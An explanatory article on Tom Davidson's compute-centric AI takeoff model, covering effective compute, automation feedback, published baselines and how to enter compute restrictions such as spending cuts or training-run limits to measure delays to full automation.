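# Simulating compute restrictions in Open Philanthropy's compute-centric takeoff model

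## What the model simulates

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how AI, AI research and the world economy could speed one another up as machines take over cognitive work. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, designed it to estimate how many years would pass between AI being able to automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. Davidson (2023) published his estimate that June in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The research group Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and built the project's website, described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The site includes a "playground" where visitors can change the model's inputs and see how the results change. The code is public in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository.

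Computing power, or compute, is the model's central quantity. More spending on compute, better chips and more chip factories all bring forward the dates it predicts, so it can also be used to simulate what happens if the world does less of any of these. Few published runs do this directly, because Davidson varied the inputs mainly to show how unsure he was of them.

The model extends Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used analogies with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute would be enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, then projected when the largest training run would reach that size. Davidson's two big changes were to make hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending, rather than at an assumed steady pace, and to have AI systems well short of human level do some of the research.

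### Effective compute

Modellers count training compute in FLOP, each FLOP being one arithmetic operation by a computer. What a given number of FLOP can achieve depends on the algorithms: one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Its unit is the FLOP as it would have performed with 2020 algorithms. For the largest training run in the world at any given date:

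effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

"Software" is the number of 2020-style FLOP that one present-day FLOP is worth. FLOP per dollar measures the quality of hardware. The last term is the world's total spending on compute multiplied by the training share, which is the fraction of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest run. The training share can rise very fast for a few years, but once it reaches its ceiling, the largest run can grow only as fast as the other factors combined.

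Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating that sum with respect to time gives

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

where g stands for a continuous growth rate. (Continuous rates run a little ahead of everyday annual ones: a g of 40% means a rise of 49% over the year.) Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example. Suppose spending grows at 30%, hardware at 40% and software at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110%, which roughly triples it each year, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. If spending stopped growing altogether, the total would fall to 80% and the same increase would take a little over 17 years. That second figure is hand arithmetic on the report's example, not a run of the model.

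Removing the same amount of growth from any of the three terms has the same effect on this sum, but the effects differ in the full simulation because chips are also used for purposes other than training.

### The distance to cover

The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP. He took the median of 1e35 from Cotra's Bio Anchors report and added one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, because Cotra's target was AI that transforms the economy, and doing every cognitive task is a higher bar. The largest publicly known training run at the time had used about 3e24 FLOP, more than 11 OOMs below his best guess.

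A "cognitive task" is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's cognitive tasks include diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. The 20% milestone is the date when AI could readily automate 20% of these weighted tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI at this level could add something like $10 trillion a year. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

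In that definition, "readily" means that reorganising the work around AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that AI is good enough at the task and that the world has enough runtime compute, the compute that runs trained AIs, to replace everyone now doing it. Full automation is the same condition at 100%. AI could reach either milestone before anyone has handed the work over to it, so its effect on the economy might come later. Takeoff length, or the final transition, is the number of years between the two milestones.

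The distance between the milestones depends on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible. If the training requirement is 1e36, a gap of 4 OOMs means that training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 1e32.

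The evidence for a gap of 4 OOMs is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might take AI from performing a fifth of tasks to performing all of them, which would make the gap about 5 OOMs. He gets a smaller estimate from studies of brain volume and IQ. By an extrapolation he calls heroic, a brain ten times larger would gain more than 100 IQ points, which looks like enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about 2 OOMs.

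The brain comparison is flawed because machines' abilities are uneven. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with a very low IQ cannot do in their head. AI might similarly be able to do a fifth of the economy's tasks long before it could do the rest, which is a reason to expect a wide gap. But the gap could also be narrow, because automating half a job is often so awkward that firms may get little out of AI until it can do nearly the whole job.

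The gap also depends on the training requirement. If 1e30 FLOP were enough for everything, Davidson's best guess for the gap would drop to 2 or 3 OOMs, because existing systems rule out a much lower starting point. If the requirement were 1e38 FLOP or more, his best guess would rise to 5 or 6 OOMs. Anyone who changes one of these inputs in the playground should probably change the other.

### One step of the simulation

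The model advances in short time steps. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is a set of three production functions, equations that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, human labour, effective compute, the current level of automation and a general productivity term. Their output determines how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with, while labour and general productivity follow paths fixed in advance. The treatment of automation comes from growth economics, where Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones and others had already modelled machines taking over tasks one by one.

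At each step, the simulation multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and dollars to get the effective compute in the largest training run, then uses a curve to find the share of tasks that AI can perform at that level. The curve passes through 20% at 1e32 FLOP and 100% at 1e36, and Davidson interpolates between those points. The simulation also checks whether there is enough runtime compute to use AI for those tasks everywhere, and in the best-guess case there nearly always is. Davidson calculates that by the time anyone could carry out a 1e36 run, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting AI. A shortage of chips would therefore delay automation mostly by making the largest training run smaller, and much less by leaving too few chips to run the resulting AI.

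Developers might also use that surplus to get around a limit on training, because an AI that thinks for longer can match one trained with more compute. Davidson found that adding this trade-off to the model brought the best-guess dates forward by about five years.

Next, AI takes over the tasks it can do and people move to the others. If AI automates half of all tasks, each remaining task has twice as many people working on it. AI at least matches the old human output on its half, so total output doubles. The number of AIs can then grow far beyond the number of workers they replaced, which could raise output by up to another factor of four before the human tasks limit further growth. The overall gain is therefore between twofold and eightfold. More generally, if AI automates a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's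 guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. The factor is between 1.25 and about 2 for x = 20%, and between 4 and 64 for x = 75%.

The same reasoning applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of output. The full model also includes a limit that the simple formula lacks, because it assumes that some tasks can only ever be done by machines and equipment, not by people or AIs. Davidson's "wild guess" is that with unlimited AI workers and no new equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, physical compute takes the place of equipment, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. A cut in chip supply therefore slows algorithmic progress as well.

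At the end of each step, software research raises the efficiency of algorithms, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and a larger economy spends more on compute. Better software works immediately on all existing chips, but better chip designs have no effect until factories produce them. The model tracks the year's new chips separately from the accumulated stock. The next step then begins with a larger training run.

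A larger training run lets AI perform new tasks, and more runtime compute lets more AIs work on the tasks AI already performs. Both increase research, which increases effective compute, creating a feedback loop.

How early does this start to matter? The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for software research in which

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

with L for human researchers, C for the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f for the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. Research input then grows at (1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C). If effective compute is growing at 100% a year, AI contributes f × 100%. Davidson expects human investment in software research to grow at about 25% a year in this period, so AI becomes the larger force once f passes roughly a quarter. Hardware research gives about the same answer. For spending on compute the crossover comes later, at around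 45%, since physical capital does more of the work in the wider economy. All these thresholds rise somewhat once bottlenecks enter the calculation. Up to about the 20% milestone, then, human money does most of the pushing, and most of the acceleration from automation falls inside the final transition.

### Why research gets harder

Davidson links research to progress using what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Each time the total research ever done in a field doubles, the technology doubles r times. He estimates from historical data that r is about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software, and is much less certain about the software estimate.

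The rule builds in diminishing returns. Doubling a cumulative total means doing as much work again as everyone has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress therefore keeps slowing if research budgets stay flat, and steady exponential progress requires exponentially growing research effort. The report gives rough numbers for software. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of algorithms every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes it would take about 100 times more, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI can do every cognitive task. No human workforce could supply that quickly. A hundred million AI researchers, which he considers a conservative figure for that date, could do it in about a month.

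Once AIs do all the software research, progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if r is above 1 and dies away if r is below 1. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative total of research. The next doubling will need 2,000 researcher-years, but better software will let the same chips run 2^r times as many researchers. If r is 1.25, that makes about 2,380 researchers, and the second doubling takes around ten months. If r is 0.8, it makes about 1,740, and the doubling takes nearly fourteen months. These figures are hand arithmetic and hold the workforce constant within each doubling. Davidson estimates that r is just above 1 and expects it to fall as the easier discoveries run out. If it stayed above 1, software progress could keep accelerating without any new chips, at least until researchers ran short of compute for their experiments.

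Under this rule, extra research spending is also slow to improve hardware, because only cumulative research counts. When annual spending starts growing faster, the cumulative total's growth rate rises slowly. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual hardware research spending jumped from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total would take about eight years to pass 10%. A cut in the growth of research funding slows hardware progress with a similar lag.

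### Wake-up

In the model, human investment in AI keeps growing at roughly its recent pace until AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. At that point, which Davidson calls "wake-up", governments and companies recognize the technology's value and investment speeds up. Growth in hardware research, for instance, rises from about 4% a year to 17%, and the training share starts to climb steeply. Davidson argues for a jump of this kind because AI might add tens of trillions of dollars a year before it can do everything, far more than the tens of billions that investors were putting into AI software and chips when he wrote.

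Modelling wake-up as a single switch is a simplification, and Davidson calls the investment assumptions "hacky". *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 review of the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his wake-up date as around 2034 and describes it as far too conservative. The review treats wake-up as a gradual process that had probably already begun.

The switch matters a good deal for a restriction that starts early. In the model, wake-up depends on AI's capabilities, which depend on the size of the largest training run. Smaller training runs therefore delay the surge in investment, in addition to their direct effect. A visible government clampdown on compute might itself alert people to the technology's importance, but the model doesn't represent this.

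### The best-guess run

With every input at its best-guess value, the simulation reaches full automation in about 2044, after a takeoff of about five years. Subtraction puts the 20% milestone near 2039. (When Epoch AI sampled the inputs at random instead, the median takeoff came out nearer three years.)

Davidson built up to the five-year figure in stages. He started with a toy calculation in which only human investment drives progress. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 once the training share has hit its ceiling. At the average of about 0.5, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years. The Full Takeoff Model adds further delays and bottlenecks, and takeoff lasts about 12 years with AI automation switched off and about five with it on. Both figures come from published model runs, and the feedback loop from automation accounts for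 the difference. Dividing the 4 OOMs by each duration gives an average speed of about 0.33 OOMs a year without the loop and 0.8 with it.

Davidson also published a comparison with Bio Anchors at three levels of difficulty:

| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
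| 1e39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

The two columns of dates mark slightly different events. Cotra forecast transformative AI, which is a lower bar than full automation, so the table understates how much earlier the newer model's forecast is. Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to AI speeding up its own development and about two to faster growth in spending on training, while some other features of the model push the dates later.

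A shorter takeoff can finish later than a longer one. With the training requirement held fixed, a narrower gap means that AI capable of helping with research arrives later, and progress until then continues at the slower human pace. While playing with the model, Davidson found that changing the inputs to make takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years. A restriction can likewise affect both the date of full automation and the length of the final transition, and the two effects may go in different directions.

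The 2044 forecast is out of date. A later re-run, *Takeoff speeds update*, replaced two of the inputs. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. AI systems could also already do perhaps 1–10% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to around 1e32 FLOP. With these changes, the model forecast full automation around 2030. The 2023 run still has the fullest published documentation, so it is useful for studying how the model responds to a change, but a delay measured in that run would not be the same length if AI progressed as fast as the update assumes.

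Because of the feedback loop, the identity alone is also not enough to work out what a restriction would do. A one-off tenfold cut in the effective compute of the largest training run is a loss of 1 OOM. The world would need three years to make that up at the average speed of the simulation without automation, and about 15 months at the average speed of the simulation with it. Both figures are hand calculations, and the second assumes that the loop continues undisturbed after the cut. A cut in chips would disturb it, because fewer chips mean a smaller training run and so fewer automated tasks, fewer AIs working on the tasks already automated, and fewer experiments for software researchers, all of which slow the recovery. The recovery time also depends on when the cut happens. Early in the final transition, progress is slower than the simulation's average and regaining an OOM takes more than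 15 months, but near the end, when software doubles in months, the world could regain it very quickly.

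## Setting a baseline and measuring a delay

To measure how long a restriction delays full automation, a researcher has to run the Full Takeoff Model once as a baseline and once more, changing only the inputs that represent the restriction. The delay is the difference between the two dates of full automation. The baseline needs about as much thought as the restriction, because published baselines reach full automation anywhere from 2028 to 2044, and the same cut in compute causes a longer delay in some of them than in others.

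### Running the model

The playground is the easiest place to start. A visitor loads the best-guess preset, writes down the dates in the results tables, changes one input and compares the new dates with the old ones. Epoch AI also put four ready-made reports on the site: a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs with randomly sampled inputs, a second Monte Carlo analysis with a lower training requirement, a rough ranking of the inputs by importance, and a comparison of several scenarios.

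The playground is awkward for precise measurements, so anyone planning more than a handful of runs is better off with the code. According to the instructions from Epoch AI, the user installs the repository, copies an online spreadsheet of inputs, edits the copy and makes it public. Every command then begins with `poetry run python -m` and ends with `-w` and the spreadsheet's address. The part in between decides what happens:

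| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `ftm.core.model` | One run with every input at its best guess |
| `ftm.analysis.exploration_analysis` | Three runs, with all inputs at their conservative, best-guess or aggressive values |
| the same, with `-t PARAMETER_NAME` added at the end | Three runs that vary one input and hold the others at their best guess |
| `ftm.analysis.sensitivity_analysis` | The one-input comparison for every input in turn |
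| `ftm.analysis.mc_analysis` | A Monte Carlo analysis |
| `ftm.analysis.timelines_report` | Nine scenarios: conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs, each with short, middling and long timelines |

The `-t` option is the most useful of these for simulating a restriction. If the user enters the restricted value in the spreadsheet as the "conservative" one, the baseline and restricted runs appear side by side. "Conservative" here means a slower takeoff, which doesn't always mean a later date. For example, a wide effective FLOP gap counts as conservative but brings full automation forward. The sensitivity analysis also ranks inputs by their effect on takeoff length, so an input that delays both milestones by the same amount would rank near the bottom, however long the delay.

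Recording which version of the model produced a figure is useful because published results differ. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while Davidson reports 2043 and 2.9 years. The later re-run that moved the forecast to around 2030 started from an original date of about 2040, not 2044. The meaning of the inputs also varies slightly. The code's instructions treat the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, while Davidson describes them as the limits of the sampling range. Differences of this size could obscure a delay of a year or two, so the baseline and the restricted run have to come from the same version.

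### Reading off the delay

In any single run, the date of full automation is the date of the 20% milestone plus the takeoff length. Subtracting the baseline run from the restricted run gives

delay = shift of the 20% milestone + change in takeoff length

Either term can be negative, so the two can partly cancel. Davidson found that changes to the inputs made takeoff two years shorter but full automation three years later, which means the 20% milestone came five years later (calculated by hand from the published comparison). Someone who looked only at takeoff length would wrongly conclude that the changes sped up AI.

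Two restrictions can also cause the same delay in different ways. One might move both milestones back by three years, while another might leave the 20% milestone where it was and stretch the final transition from five years to eight. The difference matters because, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a longer takeoff allows more time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and more time for governments and the public to react to warning signs. So both the delay to the 20% milestone and the change in takeoff length need reporting, not just the total delay.

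The identity holds within a pair of runs but not for medians. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the project's site, the median dates for the 20% milestone and full automation are 2038.3 and 2043.3, five years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. This happens because the run in the middle of one ranking is usually not in the middle of another, and because takeoff lengths have a long upper tail, with a tenth of them above 12.5 years. The identity nearly holds for means, since the mean dates are 2046.5 and 2051.5 and the mean takeoff is 5.1 years. But 11% of the runs don't reach full automation before 2100, so calculating a mean requires leaving them out or assigning them a date.

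The safe way to measure a delay by Monte Carlo is to run the model twice on each set of sampled inputs, once with the restriction and once without, calculate the delay for each pair of runs, and take the median delay.

### The published baselines

Four baselines cover most of the range:

| Baseline | Training requirement | Full automation | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-guess run | 1e36 FLOP | about 2044 | about 5 years |
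| Monte Carlo, medians | median about 1e36 | 2043.3 | 2.9 years |
| Aggressive Monte Carlo, medians | median about 1e31 | 2033.7 | 1.7 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's setting | 3e29 FLOP | mid-2028 | not published |

The Monte Carlo analysis has almost the same central date as the best-guess run, but a tenth of its runs reach full automation by 2029.6 and a fifth take until after 2070. Its median takeoff is shorter than the best-guess run's for two reasons. First, some samples make research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Second, the sampling procedure redraws any set of inputs that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This rules out many of the widest gaps and lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

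Davidson ran the aggressive version because his median requirement of 1e36 is high compared with some other people's. Cutting the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years. The middle 80% of the aggressive version's runs reach full automation between 2027 and 2055.

Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave feedback on the report, used a still lower median requirement of 3e29. He had assumed this number in an earlier story about how the next few years of AI might go, and he put it into the playground when the model came out. He also suggested, as optional changes, narrowing the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 and doubling the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. In the resulting run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024, 32% in 2026, and all of them by mid-2028.

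The same restriction causes different delays in these baselines partly because they reach full automation at different times. A restriction that begins in January 2030 has about 14 years to slow progress before full automation in the best-guess run, but less than four in a run that follows the aggressive median. In Kokotajlo's run, it comes too late to have any effect.

When a loss occurs in the run also matters, because the world recovers faster near the end. Davidson published median doubling times for hardware and software at various distances from full automation. The last column below, calculated by hand from the sum of the two growth rates, shows how long hardware and software alone would take to increase effective compute tenfold at the pace of that moment.

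| Years before full automation | Hardware doubling time | Software doubling time | Time to gain 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |

These figures are rough, since the two medians come from different runs and progress speeds up while the world catches up. Still, a tenfold loss in 2034 would fall ten years before the end of the best-guess run, when progress is slow and the loss causes a long delay. In a baseline that ends in 2036, it would fall two years before the end and cause a much shorter delay.

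The delay also depends on the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. If AI is easy to train, that share is still small when the final transition begins, so developers who lose some of their chip supply can compensate by putting more of their remaining chips into one run. With a training requirement of 1e36, the share has probably reached its ceiling by then, so they can't compensate this way. All of this suggests that delays measured in the 2044 baseline are somewhat too long for anyone who expects AI sooner.

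### The 2022 starting values against later data

The model starts in 2022, so its first few years can be checked against real training runs. The largest known training run at that time had used 2e24 to 3e24 FLOP and cost roughly $10 million. By 2025 the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5e26 FLOP. That is roughly 170 times the 2022 figure, or 2.2 OOMs in about three years. This fits the longer trend, in which the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok-3 became the first model above 1e26 FLOP in February 2025, and an extrapolation by Epoch AI puts the number of such models at about 30 by the start of 2027.

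Effective compute grows much more slowly in the best-guess run than it has in real training runs. It rises from 3e24 FLOP in 2022 to 1e32 around 2039, which is 7.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in about 17 years, or 0.44 OOMs a year (calculated by hand). Real training runs grew by about 0.7 OOMs a year in physical compute alone, before counting algorithmic improvements.

Epoch AI broke the growth since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips per run (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). In the model's terms, the last two are mostly spending, because a developer pays for more chips or for the same chips over a longer time. Together they grew about 2.6-fold a year, or 0.41 OOMs, compared with 0.15 OOMs for faster chips.

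Spending on chips is harder to compare. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the market for AI chips in 2022 at about $20 billion, out of total semiconductor revenue of about $550 billion. In the model, the world's spending on compute grows 22% a year after wake-up, doubling about every three years. Davidson got this number by averaging three loose comparisons: the growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

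At 22% a year, a $20 billion market would have grown to a little under $40 billion by 2025. AI investment that year was on track to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of that money goes to buildings and power supplies rather than chips, but not enough to explain the gap. Davidson had also cited market forecasts of 15-fold growth by 2030, to about $300 billion, and these look too slow as well.

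This doesn't quite refute the 22%, which describes how fast the world can expand total chip production. Production of AI chips can grow much faster for a while by displacing other products in existing factories. The model is more clearly wrong about timing. Its surge in investment doesn't begin until wake-up, and the median wake-up year in the *Monte Carlo analysis* is 2036.6. Companies began spending on that scale more than a decade earlier.

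Kokotajlo's baseline has a requirement of 3e29 FLOP and a gap of 2 OOMs, so training AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks takes 3e27 FLOP. If algorithms have improved by 0.4 OOMs a year since 2022, the rate Davidson gives for the previous decade, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 8e27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This baseline therefore implies that AI could do 20% of these tasks by 2025. If there was also enough runtime compute, the 20% milestone has already passed, and a restriction that starts now can only cause a delay by lengthening takeoff.

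### Correcting the baseline

The simplest correction is to raise the growth rates until the simulated training runs match the real ones. In the later re-run, the training share grows by 150% a year before wake-up instead of 55%, and the share of world resources that goes to hardware research grows by 14% a year instead of 1%. The inputs to software research grow 2.4-fold a year, which at the original returns of 1.25 makes algorithms about three times as efficient each year. Total spending on semiconductors keeps its original growth rate, because the AI boom had not yet noticeably raised the world's chip output. That choice probably has little effect on the length of takeoff, because raising the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff by only about four months.

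In published runs of the model, the faster growth alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the training requirement, to 2e32, moves it to 2032, and making both changes moves it to late 2028. The growth rates rest on fairly good data, but the requirement depends on a guess that AI in 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. A sensible compromise is to correct the growth rates in every baseline and try several requirements, adjusting the gap each time.

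The correction also makes wake-up matter much less, because in the re-run the training share and the human inputs to research grow at about the same pace before wake-up as after it. An early restriction can no longer postpone the surge in investment, so most of the delay that came from postponing it disappears.

Extending the recent growth of training runs indefinitely would also be a mistake. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, compute per run will grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold (calculated by hand). Developers might respond by buying chips faster.

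The training share is approaching its limit, which Davidson puts at about 10% of the world's compute. He estimated that in 2022 the world's graphics processors, running non-stop for a year, could perform about 2e28 FLOP, or up to 2e29 if phones and other weaker devices are included. Growing those totals at the report's annual rates of 22% for chip numbers and 25% for hardware quality gives 8e28 to 8e29 by 2025. A tenth of that is 16 to 160 times Grok 4's training run, so the share had only about 1 to 2 OOMs left to rise. Davidson had expected to reach that point around 2030. These figures were calculated by hand and may well understate the stock of AI chips, which has probably grown faster than the report assumed. At a baseline growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the share would rise 1 OOM in two and a half years and 2 OOMs in five.

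Another option for a Monte Carlo baseline is to extend Davidson's method of discarding samples that contradict the present. One could discard samples that reach full automation before the end of 2026, and those whose largest training run in 2025 is far from 5e26 FLOP.

### Two baselines by hand

Dividing the effective FLOP gap by the growth rate of effective FLOP gives an estimate of the time needed to cross the gap, which can be used to check the simulation. The calculation also shows which part of that growth a restriction removes.

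The eight years that Davidson gives for a takeoff without AI automation is a rounded figure. Developers cross 1 of the 4 OOMs by raising the training share, which leaves 3 for everything else, at about 0.4 OOMs a year:

(4 − 1) / 0.4 = 7.5 years

How fast the share rises doesn't affect the answer, as long as it finishes rising within the 7.5 years, because the other factors keep growing in the meantime. The 0.4 OOMs a year is the sum of growth in chip spending, software and hardware. Chip spending, growing at 22% a year, contributes about 0.10, and software, at 31%, about 0.13. That leaves about 0.17 for hardware, which corresponds to a growth rate of 39%, between its slow start after wake-up and the 85% it would eventually reach.

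For the case with automation, Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, use a gap of 3.5 OOMs and a speed of 1.3 OOMs a year:

3.5 / 1.3 = 2.7 years

The slides round this to three, and give a range from half a year (1 OOM at 2 a year) to 16 years (8 OOMs at 0.5). They also include growth rates for the decade before, which makes it possible to set the three cases side by side, in OOMs a year:

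| Source of growth | Previous decade | Final transition, no automation | Final transition, with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.5 | 0.10, plus 1 OOM in total from the training share | 0.3 |
| Hardware | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Software | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.40, plus 1 OOM in total | 1.3 |

Spending was the largest source of growth in the previous decade. In the final transition, spending growth slows as developers reach the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply, while software progress doubles its pace because AI does much of the research. Software then supplies about 60% of the total growth, so restricting spending alone might leave most of the growth in place. But software's 0.8 depends partly on having enough compute. Lowering the spending figure by hand while leaving software at 0.8 assumes that AI researchers can manage just as well with fewer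 chips, so the calculation tends to understate the delay.

Both calculations cover only the takeoff term of the delay. The other term depends on the distance from 2022 to the 20% milestone, which is 7.5 OOMs if the milestone takes 1e32 FLOP. At the previous decade's pace of 1 OOM a year, the world would reach the milestone by about 2030. Adding the best-guess takeoff of five years gives 2035, close to the late-2034 date from the re-run that changed only the growth rates.

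## Turning a restriction into model inputs

The Full Takeoff Model's inputs describe how fast spending, research and training runs grow and where that growth stops. It has no setting for a tax, an export control or a treaty, so simulating a restriction means deciding which inputs it would change. The table lists four restrictions with their inputs. Most of the values come from the *Takeoff speeds report*, and the rates are continuous and apply after wake-up.

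| Restriction | Input | Baseline | Slow end of the plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less money for chips | Growth of world spending on compute | 22% a year | 10% a year |
| | Ceiling on that spending | 10% of world output | none given |
| Slower hardware progress | Growth of hardware research spending | 17% a year | 8% a year |
| | Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| | Hardware adoption delay | 1 year | 2.5 years |
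| Capped chip supply | No direct input; spending on compute is the nearest substitute | as above | as above |
| Limit on single training runs | Growth of the training share | 75% or 110% a year | 55% a year |
| | Ceiling on the training share | about 10% | none given |

The slow values are convenient for a first run, but they describe how slowly compute might grow in a world that is trying to expand it as fast as it can. A government that wanted less compute could push growth far below them.

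Davidson's documents are also inconsistent in places. The full report gives the training share's growth rate as 75% in one passage and 110% in another. The summary gives both a threefold annual rise and a growth rate of 72%, but a 72% rate only doubles the share in a year, and tripling it takes 110%. The difference is large enough to matter, so anyone restricting this input should record the value that the baseline run used.

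### Level cuts, growth cuts and ceilings

Two restrictions on the same input can behave very differently. Suppose spending on compute grows at 22% a year. A level cut might halve spending once and then let it grow at 22% again. A growth cut might leave today's spending alone but lower the rate to 11%. A ceiling might let spending triple at the usual pace and then hold it there. This table, calculated by hand, shows how far spending would fall short of the baseline in orders of magnitude (OOMs):

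| Years after the restriction starts | Level cut: half | Growth cut: 22% to 11% | Ceiling: three times today's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.43 |

The level cut takes full effect on the first day and keeps spending a little over three years behind the baseline. The growth cut's shortfall starts at zero and widens steadily. The ceiling has no effect for the first five years, so it makes no difference if AI reaches full automation within that time. After that, its shortfall grows twice as fast as the growth cut's, equals it in year 10 and is the largest of the three from then on.

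Growth cuts and ceilings are easy to enter because the model has inputs for both. Level cuts are harder. Davidson had the same problem with one-time increases. He worried that the model was too conservative because wake-up only makes hardware research spending grow faster, when in reality spending might also jump once. A user could lower the model's 2022 starting values, but that puts the cut in the past and makes the first few simulated years inconsistent with historical data.

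For training runs there is a neater way. In the simulation, AI can perform a task once

effective compute in the largest run ≥ requirement for that task

If a restriction cuts the largest run to a fraction k of its baseline size, the condition becomes k × effective compute ≥ requirement. Dividing both sides by k gives

effective compute in the largest run ≥ requirement / k

A permanent tenfold cut in training runs is equivalent to a tenfold rise in every requirement. To model it, the user raises the training requirement from 1e36 to 1e37 FLOP and leaves the effective FLOP gap at 4 OOMs, which moves the 20% threshold from 1e32 to 1e33 FLOP. These inputs are called `full_automation_requirement` and `flop_gap` in Epoch AI's code. The gap should stay the same because the tasks haven't become harder, though it normally makes sense to widen it when raising the requirement.

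This shortcut does not change runtime compute or experiment compute, so it suits a limit on training but would understate the effect of a tenfold cut in the world's chips.

### Less money for chips

Davidson treats world spending on compute as roughly the number of chips, and FLOP per dollar as FLOP per chip. He does this because he expects that after wake-up, buyers will be willing to pay for far more compute than they can get, so the world's compute will depend on how fast factories can make chips and engineers can improve them. He ignores the possibility that high demand bids up prices.

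A budget cut belongs in this input only if it results in fewer chips. When factories are the bottleneck, a modest tax on AI chips might mostly reduce manufacturers' profits without reducing chip production. A tax heavy enough to stop companies from building new factories would be a growth cut. If chip prices doubled and budgets stayed the same, buyers would get half as many chips, which would be a level cut of 0.3 OOMs.

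Spending in the model is a share of world output multiplied by world output, so the growth rate the user enters is that of the share. Davidson assumes that output grows at about 3% a year before AI speeds it up, so for spending to grow at 22%, the share must grow at about 19%. To simulate spending growth of 10%, the user would set the share's growth to 7%. Setting it to zero still lets spending grow at 3%.

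### Slower hardware progress

The three hardware inputs in the table represent different policies. Smaller research budgets can be entered as lower research spending. A restriction that makes each dollar of research less productive, for example by preventing scientists in different countries from working together, is closer to a cut in returns. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would show up at least partly in the adoption delay, the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release.

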